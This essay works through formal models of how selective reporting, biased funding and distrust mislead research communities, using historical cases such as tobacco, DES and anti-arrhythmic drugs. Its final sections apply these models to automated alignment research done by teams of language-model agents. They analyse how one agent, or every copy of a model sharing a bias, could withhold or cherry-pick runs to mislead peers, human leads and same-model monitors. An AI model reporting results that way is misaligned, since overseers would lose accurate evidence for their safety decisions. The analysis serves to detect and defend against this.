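Fabrication misleads a trusting reader more than withholding does. Inventing 50 failures lowers the reader's log-odds by 10 and requires no experiments, whereas 50 genuine runs reported singly lower them by 4.5. If withholding is the better strategy, it must be because of what happens when somebody checks.

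An investigator who asks for the raw data behind an invented study may find that there are none, or that they don't add up. With a selectively reported study, the investigator would find nothing wrong with the data, because the runs are real and the records accurate. Repeating the study would probably fail to confirm its result, but honest studies with only ten runs often fail to replicate too. To expose the selection, the investigator has to find out what other runs the propagandist did.

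*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) presents an economic model of persuasion in which the sender can prove that each disclosed result is real, but cannot prove that none have been left out.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an expert who runs one experiment in public and can then run more in private. It shows that the chance to hide results makes a difference only if the reader is unsure how many extra experiments the expert could have run. If the reader knows that the limit is five extra experiments, the expert can prove that no results are hidden by reporting five, even if the experiments were worthless.

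The readers in that model are also warier than those in Weatherall and colleagues' model. They know that the expert may have concealed something, so they discount the expert's statements. The ability to hide results can therefore leave the expert worse off than a binding promise to run no further experiments. This means a propagandist does best with readers who don't suspect that any results are hidden.

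Dai and colleagues note that falsifying data is less common than hiding or delaying results, and usually brings harsher penalties. They cite legal filings revealing that GSK had concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. The harsher penalties for falsification fit the view that withholding results is safer for a propagandist, though they could be harsher partly because fraud is easier to prove.

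### Other ways to mislead with real data

Researchers can also mislead with genuine data without withholding a whole study. They can stop collecting data at a convenient moment, try several analyses and report the best one, or change which outcome counts as the main result. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) use *p-hacking* for practices that turn a non-significant result from a single dataset into a significant one, and treat the decision not to publish a study as a separate problem. The difference matters because a complete list of studies would reveal which ones were missing, but not how researchers had analysed the rest.

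Stopping early does little harm to a reader who uses Bayes' rule, as long as the researcher reports every run. Suppose the propagandist keeps testing B until failures are well ahead, then stops and publishes everything. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) applies *Ville's inequality* to this problem. Under this inequality, the chance of ever reaching evidence of k to 1 against the truth is at most 1/k, even if the propagandist checks after every run. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a similar guarantee for a broad class of stopping rules.

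In the 50-run example, withholding the successes lowered the reader's log-odds by about 4.5 on average, equivalent to evidence of about 90 to 1 against the truth. A propagandist who can discard runs faces no limit on how likely they are to mislead the reader this much, but one who must report every run and can only choose when to stop has at most about a 1 in 90 chance of ever producing evidence that strong against the truth, even with unlimited runs.

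Readers who rely on significance tests lack this protection. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that a researcher with unlimited resources who keeps testing the data will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect. These readers need to know the stopping rule as well as the data, so they can demand stronger evidence when a researcher has tested the data many times.

Choosing among outcomes or analyses is a different problem, because the researcher can do it after collecting all the data. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated datasets with no real effect, where an honest researcher would get a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to about 40% when the researcher measured ten unrelated outcomes and reported whichever was significant. It was almost 30% when the researcher tried up to twelve methods of excluding outliers.

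Larger samples help against withholding results but gave no protection against switching outcomes. Recording the planned outcome and analysis before the data come in helps against switching.

Some evidence suggests that p-hacking alone does limited damage. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) used text-mining and found p-hacking throughout science, but its effect seemed weak compared with the real effects researchers were measuring. The paper concluded that p-hacking probably doesn't drastically change the consensus from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. This is less reassuring about withheld studies, because a meta-analysis of published work leaves them out.

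A sponsor can mislead people even while reporting every experiment, by choosing uninformative ones. Schöppl modelled this with a quarter of the agents preferring the experiments expected to reveal least about the hypothesis. From about the tenth step, the community's average error was higher than without these agents, and the community had not fully recovered by step 100. The effect was milder than when the same share of agents published only misleading results, but neither a list of studies nor a planned analysis would have prevented it.

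Real research often combines several of these practices. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* followed 105 antidepressant trials in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records. The FDA requires companies to register in advance any trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. It considered 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, but only 25 of the others were.

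Leaving trials unpublished would alone have raised the share of positive results from 50% of all trials to 68% of published ones. The articles on ten of the 25 published negative trials also presented them as positive, by omitting unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome for a secondary one, which brought the share to 81%. A doctor who tracked down every missing trial would still have misread those ten without the FDA's reviews.

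## A biased member inside the research community

Misleading a researcher can do more damage than misleading a reader, who runs no experiments and so doesn't affect the research itself. A misled researcher may change what she tests next, and everyone who relies on her results then gets different evidence.

*The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) places a source of misleading results inside the research community. Its historical example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomized trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s. Many consulted a free handbook whose entries came from the manufacturers, and its entry on DES mentioned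 no contrary evidence until 1969.

### A company that never changes its mind

In the model, doctors choose between two drugs without knowing how well either works. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then revises her view based on her own results and those of her neighbours in the network. The network also includes a drug company, which tests only its own drug, reports its results to every doctor and never revises its view. Holman and Bruner call the company an *intransigently biased agent*.

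The company draws its results from a shifted distribution. If its drug cures 50% of patients and the bias is 0.03, its studies come out as though the drug cured 53%. The shift represents the many subtle ways manufacturers bias their trials. Weatherall and colleagues point out that their own propagandist's runs, by contrast, are as likely to succeed as anyone else's.

Suppose the rival drug cures 51% of patients and all the doctors correctly prefer it. Only the company is then testing its own drug, so the doctors' estimates of that drug slowly rise towards 53%. When one doctor's estimate passes 51%, she switches. Her results reflect the drug's true, lower cure rate, so they pull down her estimate and her neighbours'. Once enough doctors have switched, their combined results outweigh the company's and they return to the better drug. The company is then the only source of results for its drug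 again and the estimates start to rise, so the doctors' agreement on the better drug is always temporary.

Two honest studies offset one of the company's, because the average of 53%, 50% and 50% is 51%. In general, if the better drug leads by g and the company's bias is b, offsetting each biased study takes (b − g)/g honest studies of the same size.

Holman and Bruner measured how often the doctors used the better drug in the last 1,000 rounds of a 2,000-round simulation. Six doctors arranged in a wheel, with one at the hub and five around the rim, used it 42% of the time, compared with 63% in a complete network. This reversed the Zollman effect, in which sparse communication helps a community find the truth.

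Assuming a bias of 0.03, the two-to-one balance comes close to both figures. In the complete network everyone hears everyone, so two doctors using the company's drug at any time are enough, and the other four, or 67%, can use the better one. In the wheel, a doctor on the rim hears only from the hub and two neighbours. The hub hears all five rim doctors and can stay with the better drug, so about two thirds of the rim doctors need to be on the company's drug, which leaves 44% of the six on the better one.

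In a denser network, fewer doctors therefore need to keep refuting the company. Holman and Bruner still consider this a second-best solution, because some doctors must always be giving patients the worse drug.

### Learning whom to trust

Holman and Bruner then let the doctors decide how much weight to give each source. Each doctor keeps a bin of balls for every member of the network, and a source's weight is its share of all her balls. When a source reports a study, she runs a t-test, which measures how far the result lies from what she expected, relative to the chance variation in a study of that size. She then changes the number of balls in that source's bin by

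$$\Lambda\,(1.96-|t|)$$

where t is the test score and Λ (lambda) is a positive constant. A score of 1.96 is the usual threshold for a significant result. Sources with unsurprising results gain balls, and sources with surprising ones lose them.

The rule made a large difference when the drugs cured 51% and 50% of patients and the company's bias was 0.08. With fixed connections, the doctors almost never came to prescribe the better drug. The balance would predict this for a small community, since it now takes seven honest studies to offset each of the company's. With learned trust, the doctors prescribed the better drug 80% of the time. Often every doctor ended up ignoring the company and giving the other doctors roughly equal weight.

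Surprisingly, the doctors did better when the company was highly biased, because a large bias is easier to detect. For a doctor who correctly expects the company's drug to cure 50% of patients, the company's average t-score is about 2b√N, where b is the company's bias and N is the number of patients per study. The table shows the average change in a source's balls after each study if Λ is 1.

| Bias of the source | Studies of 100 patients | Studies of 500 patients |
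|---|---|---|
| None | +1.16 | +1.16 |
| 0.03 | +1.02 | +0.54 |
| 0.05 | +0.79 | −0.29 |
| 0.08 | +0.31 | −1.62 |

With studies of 100 patients, a company with a bias of 0.03 keeps almost as much weight as an honest doctor, while one with a bias of 0.08 ends up with about a quarter as much. If a company's influence is its weight multiplied by its bias, its influence is greatest at a bias of around 0.05. With 500 patients per study, a bias of that size already reduces trust in the company. In the simulations, too, larger studies made the better drug more likely to win.

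The rule sometimes fails. In some simulations, a minority of doctors kept listening to the company because its early results had shaped their expectations, so its later results looked normal to them.

Testing one study at a time also gives little protection against a propagandist who only withholds results. Suppose a treatment works 55% of the time, and the propagandist reports only ten-run studies with more failures than successes. About nine in ten of these have three or four successes, which isn't surprising enough for the propagandist to lose any balls. A doctor can notice the bias only by looking at the source's whole record, which never includes a favourable study. An honest researcher would get five unfavourable studies in a row about once in 800 attempts.

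### When the experimenters stop testing

The doctors in Holman and Bruner's model can recover from a mistake, because a doctor who switches to the company's drug starts producing honest results about it. In the standard model, scientists cannot recover this way when the propagandist defends the familiar treatment, A, against a better new one, B, because those who go back to A produce no more evidence about B.

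In Weatherall and colleagues' model, the propagandist does not report to the scientists. The log-odds arithmetic gives an idea of what would happen if a propagandist who runs experiments did. In a complete network of ten scientists doing ten-run studies with a success rate of 0.55, each honest study of B adds 0.20 to everyone's log-odds on average, as it does for readers, and each study the propagandist runs subtracts 0.16. A propagandist who runs five studies a round therefore subtracts about 0.8, as much as four honest scientists add.

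| Scientists testing B | Average change in everyone's log-odds per round |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.2 |
| 5 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −0.8 |

If more than four scientists are testing B, confidence in it tends to rise and doubters start testing it too, which strengthens the evidence further. With fewer than four, confidence falls, and each scientist who stops testing B reduces the evidence for it by another 0.2 a round. When starting credences are uniform between 0 and 1, three or fewer of the ten scientists test B at the start about 17% of the time.

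An honest community can also abandon B, but the risk is limited. In a complete network everyone sees the same results, so testing continues until the most hopeful scientist gives up on B. The most hopeful of ten starts with a credence of 0.91 on average, or odds of ten to one. By Ville's inequality, a scientist who starts with those odds and sees only honest results has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling below 0.5.

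Withholding results removes this guarantee. A propagandist who conducts 13 ten-run studies a round outweighs all ten scientists, and so does one who conducts just 23 single-run studies and reports only the failures. If the scientists trust every report and the research goes on long enough, even the most hopeful of them will almost certainly give up.

The propagandist also makes the error harder to undo. In an honest community, credences stay where they were when the last scientist stopped testing B. Some may be only just below 0.5, so a little outside evidence could restart the research. But a propagandist who keeps reporting lowers everyone's log-odds by another 0.8 each round. After ten rounds, it would take about 40 honest studies to reverse the drop, and nobody in the community has a reason to run one.

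Dense communication helps here, as it did with the drug company. In a cycle network, each scientist sees at most three honest studies a round, worth 0.6. The propagandist with five studies outweighs them even if everyone starts by testing B.

### Funding the researchers with convenient methods

Even if every researcher is honest and reports everything, a company can change what a community believes by funding researchers whose methods already tend to give the answer the company wants. Holman and Bruner call this *industrial selection* (*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, 2017).

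Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Hampton (2015) recalls in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* that, because rhythm disturbances often come before an early death after a heart attack, it seemed obvious that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. Researchers disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard looked at whether patients died, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle looked at whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

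Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. The companies also chose Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. During the 1980s the quicker measure became the default, even among researchers without industry money. When Winkle found that the drugs could have deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

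In 1989 a large randomized trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial.

To check that selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers and did not let funding affect anyone's beliefs or methods. The researchers choose between a drug that works 45% of the time and no treatment, which works 50% of the time. They measure success differently, so the drug looks better to some than to others, and they do different numbers of runs. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer adopts the methods of an existing member, most often a productive one.

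The company pays for extra runs by any researcher whose method makes its drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. These grants made the community less likely to reach the right conclusion, and larger grants reduced the chance further. The grants increase the amount of data biased toward the drug, and they also affect who trains newcomers. A typical researcher does 75 runs a round, so one with a grant for 100 more is over twice as likely to train a newcomer as an unfunded colleague. When everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to select and the effect disappeared.

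Public funding based on merit made the problem worse. In one set of simulations, a public agency funded everyone who did at least 75 runs a round, counting runs that the company had paid for. Researchers' own output was spread evenly between 50 and 100 runs, so about half of those without company money qualified, compared with about 90% of those who got 20 extra runs from the company. The community did significantly better when the agency ignored company-funded runs.

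Weatherall and colleagues add that industrial selection and selective sharing can reinforce each other, because funding gives a propagandist more favourable results to share. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) lists the same practice among the ways company money can distort research on technology.

Selection for apparent success can mislead a research community even without a sponsor. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations of agents that build theories from their own experiments and copy parts of one another's theories. The agents can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have collected. A strong preference for theories that looked successful helped the community discard poor ones, but it also narrowed the range of ideas the agents explored and increased how much they overrated their own theories. When the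 agents adjusted whom they copied to maximize apparent success, their theories became less accurate.

### When distrust splits the community

Learned trust helped the doctors resist a biased company, but distrust can also harm a community in which everyone is honest. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models scientists who put less trust in colleagues with different beliefs. This is reasonable, since someone who seems to have been wrong before may be wrong again.

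When a colleague reports some evidence E, a scientist in this model isn't sure that it is real. The probability she gives it is

$$P_f(E)=1-\min(1,\,d\,m)\,\bigl(1-P_i(E)\bigr)$$

Here P_i(E) is the probability she assigned, before the report, to seeing such evidence, d is the difference between the two scientists' credences, and m sets how quickly distrust grows with that difference. If they agree, d is zero and she accepts the report completely. Once d times m reaches 1, she ignores the report.

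This kind of distrust reinforces itself. In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, two scientists have credences of 0.6 and 0.3 that B is better. The first tests B and gets seven successes in ten. Her credence rises to 0.88, while her more sceptical colleague's rises only to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the colleague will give her next report even less weight.

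Without distrust, every simulation ended in agreement, usually on the truth. With distrust, 40% of simulations across all the settings tested ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the falsehood, and 50% in stable polarization. In the polarized communities, some scientists were almost certain of B, while the rest favoured A and no longer listened to them. These percentages depend on the settings, but stronger distrust consistently left more scientists with the false belief. Even when distrust was too mild to prevent agreement, reaching it took two or three times as long.

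The split can spread across topics. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models scientists who study several unrelated questions and judge one another by their beliefs on all of them. The scientists form factions whose members tend to agree on every question.

A propagandist could take advantage of distrust, although neither model of distrust includes one. If m is 2, a scientist with a credence of 0.49 ignores a colleague with a credence of 0.99. A propagandist who pushes some scientists' credences below 0.5 could therefore cut them off from the colleagues with the strongest evidence for B, even in a complete network.

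O'Connor and Weatherall accept that ignoring some sources is crucial when one of them is biased. They suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others, instead of judging people by their beliefs. This rule would help against a propagandist who never reports a favourable study. They did not test it, and it would work badly if most sources shared the same bias.

### How far the conclusions depend on the model

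The Zollman effect shows the risk of trusting a result from a narrow range of settings. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* reports that with ten agents doing 1,000 runs each per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was under 2% when B's success rate was 0.51 and vanished at 0.525 and above. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, the cycle always found the truth and the complete network did so 99.12% of the time, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

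Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor therefore prefer other ways to stop a community from settling too early, such as having researchers who keep exploring both options. These researchers would also keep producing evidence about B after a false consensus, when it would otherwise stop for good. Against the propagandist with five studies a round, though, the community would need more than four such researchers to move towards the truth.

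The propaganda results hold over a wider range of settings. Weatherall and colleagues found the same general trends in all the settings they tried, and Holman and Bruner found that industrial selection worked in both dense and sparse networks. But changing a bandit model's settings cannot show whether a different kind of model would produce the same results.

Schöppl criticises bandit models for oversimplifying research and for having researchers make choices that are hard to justify outside particular fields such as drug trials. In Schöppl's own model, agents keep searching the finite stock of evidence whatever they currently believe. In one simulation run, agents who spread only misleading evidence led almost everyone to the wrong conclusion for a time, but the error shrank as other agents found and shared the rest of the evidence.

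The temporary harm therefore appears in both kinds of model, but the permanent false consensus appears in only one. That consensus depends on researchers abandoning an option once they doubt it and learning nothing about it from using the familiar option. These conditions are plausible where experiments are expensive and researchers must choose between them, and less plausible where someone will run the test anyway.

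Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that the results of recent simple models do not justify conclusions about actual research. They also think it does not help to make the more modest claim that the models show how something could possibly happen. They think the models could provide evidence for historical and philosophical claims, but only after more thorough robustness tests.

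Weatherall and colleagues reply that their model offers more than a bare possibility. They call it a "how-potentially" model, meaning it is realistic enough to explore processes that might really occur, and they rely on it only alongside the historical record. They add that experimental sciences also need theory to draw conclusions from data.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor use the same term, but they think a modelled effect most deserves further study if it still appears when the model is changed, or if there is good reason to believe the model's conditions hold in the real world.

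By that standard, the evidence for selective sharing with the public is fairly strong, because the tobacco record shows companies doing it. The heart drugs are a documented example of industrial selection, although Holman and Bruner acknowledge that conflicts of interest were also present. The evidence is weakest for the claim that a propagandist's selected results make honest researchers stop testing the truth. This effect follows from the assumptions of the bandit model, but neither historical case shows it happening.

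## Applying the model to automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In 2026, researchers began publishing accounts of teams of language models that do parts of this work, running experiments and reading one another's reports. Models of the tobacco strategy require experimenters, shared results and people who rely on those results, and these teams have all three. No published study appears to have applied Weatherall and colleagues' model to such a team, so what follows is an argument by analogy, whose strength depends on how the teams work.

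### Three working pipelines

A *research agent* is a language model with tools for designing, running and reporting experiments. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own prompt and context. A *pipeline* is the whole arrangement of agents, shared records, reviewers and human leads that turns results into decisions.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for humans who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

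Each of the nine instances worked in its own isolated computing environment, but they shared a forum for findings, a store for code and a server that scored their attempts. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

Their methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code, while the second best scored 0.75 on maths and worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It gained half a point, which is within the noise, and they suspect that a better set-up might have helped.

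In a broader follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 instances work on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. For each new method, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any results, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The score then went on a forum and a leaderboard.

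The agents produced 1,601 methods. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures those ideas covered, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a much larger population of about ten thousand agents. The agents study how to pretrain language models, which isn't alignment research, but a large alignment pipeline might be organised in a similar way. A few hundred are principal investigators, who belong to labs. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, the investigators decide whether to apply, and three AI judges score the proposals. Each winner directs a group of around a hundred agents. Some investigators are skeptics,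 who compete for the same funds to replicate or refute other investigators' results.

One Research City lab reported that growing a model from a smaller trained one saves about 30% of the compute. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor has opened a new call to settle it.

### Matching the parts

| In the model | In an automated pipeline |
|---|---|
| Action A | The current training method |
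| Action B | A new alignment method |
| Run | One training run with the new method, which either beats the current one or does not |
| Study | A forum post or paper that reports one or more runs |
| Honest scientist | An instance that reports all its runs |
| Propagandist | An instance that reports only the runs that favour one conclusion |
| Network | The forum, code store and leaderboard |
| Reader | A human lead, or an agent that makes decisions without running experiments |

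The propagandist's effect in this table depends only on which results it reports, not on its motive. A scheming agent and an agent with a badly worded prompt can therefore do the same damage.

The noise comes from random variation in training and the limited size of tests. The benchmarks in the August study had about 200 test examples on average. If two models each get about half the answers right on separate sets of 200 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points. A new method whose true advantage is 0.6 of a point would then beat the current one in about 55% of comparisons, which is the success rate used in most of the examples so far.

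Noise on this scale can hide real damage. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the August study, Chen and colleagues explain that their evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the target model's general abilities. With tests this small, a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear damage. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. No single drop was significant, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues reported this pattern, but an agent that wanted to hide it could have truthfully reported only that each method passed the check.

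The forum in these studies is close to a complete network. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings, and copying every finding into every agent's environment worked best. The agents also seem to use what they read. A team working on sycophancy achieved 23% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

Like the scientists in the bandit model, the agents tend to settle on one option. In the April study, agents without assigned starting points soon converged on a few ideas. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, but on two of the other failures the agents switched approach when another began to score better. In Research City, labs present results at periodic conferences, which is meant to delay convergence. Asaria and colleagues cite Zollman's work as a reason not to share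 everything immediately.

The model also assumes that agents take reports at face value. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and Matthews (2026) found that agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to check for safety failures in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems. That is some reason to doubt that colleagues would catch an agent that reports selectively, although it doesn't show that they would take all reports at face value.

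### Withholding runs and summarising them

An instance that withholds some of its own runs is practising biased production. It needs compute to run the experiments, and its reports can mislead both the other agents and the human leads. The missing runs may still be in the system's logs. Wen and colleagues kept important logs outside the agents' environments. They also point out that automated research records every negative result by default, which would make a registry of runs easier to build.

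An instance that summarises other agents' results can share selectively without running any experiments of its own. Any large pipeline will probably include one, because human leads cannot read 1,601 papers. The August pipeline already had summarisers at another point, where four instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6, called librarians, surveyed the published literature for the research agents. A team working on sycophancy achieved 29% of the possible improvement with that survey and 21% without it, again in single runs. Nothing suggests that the librarians were biased, but what they passed on seems to have affected the team's results.

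Suppose nine agents each post one ten-run study per round, and a summariser passes on only the studies that count against the new method. If the new method's success rate is 0.55, the summary lowers the lead's log-odds for the method by about 1.4 per round. To offset this, the lead would have to read everything posted by four of the nine agents.

This kind of selection is easier to expose than withheld runs, because the original posts are still on the forum. It could also do harm that the original model leaves out, because a human lead decides what the agents work on. In Research City, the mayor wrote each new call in response to the labs' earlier papers. A lead who wrongly gives up on a method can stop research on it even if every agent still believes the method works.

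### How one copy could differ from the rest

Instances of the same model have identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to its input. If only one instance reports selectively, the cause must be something other than the weights.

The prompt alone can bias an agent's conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents the same data and question but varied the opening paragraph of the prompt, which stated a belief about the answer. The agents' conclusions tended to follow that belief, although nobody had asked for a particular result. Pipelines often vary prompts on purpose. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different research direction, and Research City makes some investigators skeptics. An agent told to look for failures could report mainly failures, though neither paper tests for this.

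An instance can also differ from the others because of its context. In the August study, each agent started every attempt in a fresh session with a memory file listing what it had already tried. A mistaken note in that file could affect all of that agent's later work and no other agent's. In Research City, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. This was confusion rather than selection, but it happened to one agent among thousands.

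Developers might also fine-tune one instance for a special role, or use a different base model for it, as Chen and colleagues did for the librarians. However the difference between agents arises, one agent can affect what others investigate. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that agents instructed to persuade could redirect a peer's safety research.

### A calculation with nine agents

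Suppose nine agents test a new method that beats the current one in 55% of runs. As before, they are trying to determine whether the success rate is 55% or 45%. Each agent does ten runs per round and reads everything the others post. Honest agents report all ten runs together. A biased agent posts each failed run as a separate result and leaves out the successes.

On average, an honest agent reports 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, for a net score of +1, while a biased agent reports only the 4.5 failures, for a net score of −4.5. Each point changes every forum reader's log-odds by 0.20.

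| Biased agents | Honest agents | Average net score per round | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | +9 | +1.81 |
| 1 | 8 | +3.5 | +0.70 |
| 2 | 7 | −2 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.5 | −1.51 |

One biased agent slows the team down. Someone who starts at even odds becomes more than 99% confident in the better method after about three average rounds if all nine agents are honest, and after about seven if one is biased. With two biased agents, the team becomes steadily more confident that the better method is worse.

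A lone biased agent could do the same with more compute. The eight honest agents have a combined net score of +8, and each of the biased agent's runs has a 45% chance of producing a failure that it can report. It therefore needs about 18 runs per round to cancel the honest agents' 80 runs.

These figures assume that the honest agents keep testing the method. If they stop when their credence falls below 0.5, as in the standard model, a lone biased agent with ten runs is more dangerous. At least five of the eight honest agents must be testing the method to outweigh it, and when starting credences are uniform between 0 and 1, four or fewer honest agents start above 0.5 about 64% of the time. With exactly four, however, the average drift is only −0.1 per round, and random variation in a single round can easily be ten times as large.

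The biased agent's advantage comes mostly from posting single runs. If the forum accepted only complete ten-run studies, five biased agents would roughly balance four honest ones, and it would take six to reverse the result. But in the August pipeline each result described one method and the model trained with it, so a report of one failed run would have looked normal.

Anyone who sorted the posts by author would easily notice the selection. After two rounds, the biased agent would have posted about nine failures and no successes. An honest agent has less than a one in a thousand chance of nine failures in a row.

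The same arithmetic applies to the opposite error, which may be more worrying for safety. Suppose the new method is worse, with a success rate of 45%, and biased agents post only its successes. Two biased agents outweigh seven honest ones, so the team comes to trust the worse method. A community that wrongly favours a new option ordinarily discovers the mistake by continuing to test it, but here the seven honest agents are already testing the method and reporting every result, and they are still outweighed.

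One biased agent cannot win this way, but the others never finish refuting it either. When confidence in the method falls, honest agents stop testing it, and the biased agent's successes then raise confidence again. These effects balance when four or five honest agents are testing the method. Similarly, in Holman and Bruner's model, some doctors always had to be prescribing the worse drug.

### When every copy has the same bias

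A bias in the model's weights would affect all nine agents, so it could mislead the team even if it were much milder in each agent. The outcome in this example depends on the share of the team's successful runs that go unreported. One fully biased agent hides a ninth of them, or 11%, and two hide 22%. The break-even point is 18%, where reported successes and failures are equal. If every agent left out slightly more than 18% of its successes, the whole team would drift towards the wrong conclusion.

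No agent would then stand out, because each would report about as many successes as failures, which is unremarkable for a single researcher and the same as what its colleagues report. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources that persistently differ from the rest, but that would not identify any of these agents. Adding more agents would not help either, because each new copy would have the same bias. Extra honest copies do help when only one instance is biased, since one biased agent in a team of twenty hides only 5% of the successes.

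Identical weights also affect a team's starting credences. The chance that all nine agents on a team start below 0.5, and so never test the new method, is 1 in 512 if they draw their credences independently, but 1 in 2 if they all share a single draw. Different prompts can restore some of the variety, and they greatly improved the results in the April study.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make related mistakes, even without deliberate sabotage. Their example is a set of ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, by which they mean covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten papers rest on the same doubtful assumption, someone who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

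A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten papers each favour safety by three to one. If they are independent, together they favour it by about 59,000 to one. But if there is a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false, and a scheming model would pass all ten tests in that case, then together they favour safety by at most ten to one. This limit holds however carefully the agents did the work, and even if they reported every result.

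Reviewers can share the bias too. In the August study, the monitor that approved the agents' code was another instance of Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Bowkis and colleagues note that human reviewers also have biases in common, so replacing the monitor with people would reduce the overlap without eliminating it.

### Where the comparison strains

The effect in the nine-agent example is very small. The next table shows the same calculation for larger effects, again assuming 200-question tests on which models get about half the answers right.

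| True gain, in points | Chance that one run beats the current method | Biased agents needed to mislead a team of nine | Runs a lone biased agent needs to cancel eight honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 2 | 18 |
| 1.3 | 60% | 4 | 40 |
| 2.6 | 70% | 6 | 107 |
| 5.0 | 84% | 8 | 340 |

The improvement in the April study, from 0.23 to 0.97, was so large that selective reporting could hardly have hidden it. The model fits better where progress comes in small steps or where failures are rare. A method that prevents a harmful action once in 10,000 conversations would barely change the score on a 200-question test, but it could matter a great deal in a system with millions of users.

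Replication also takes these agents much less time than it takes doctors or drug companies. An agent needs about 230 runs to move from even odds to near-certainty. At half an hour per run, as in the August study, nine processors could finish them in about 13 hours. A human lead who doubted the consensus could order the test, whereas in the standard model nobody has a reason to reopen the question. This speed advantage may not last as the research gets harder. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when a model works on its own for days, and testing for those will take many long runs.

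But more runs don't always resolve a disagreement. The Research City lab that reported the 30% saving trained three models of each kind. The gap it was measuring was almost a hundred times larger than the differences among its conventionally trained models, so chance variation in training could not explain the gap. Other labs still got different answers. The bandit model treats every run as an independent draw with the same success rate, but much of the uncertainty in machine learning comes from choices about data and accounting that all of a lab's runs share.

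Objective scoring gives an agent less room to withhold results. In both Anthropic studies, a separate server calculated the scores. The August leaderboard ranked every scored method, so an agent in that study could not hide a scored failure by not mentioning it.

A leaderboard creates a selection effect of its own because people look at the top scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning scores are biased upwards because each winner was chosen from about 150 methods. If all the methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues retested the leading methods on new benchmarks and in simulated conversations.

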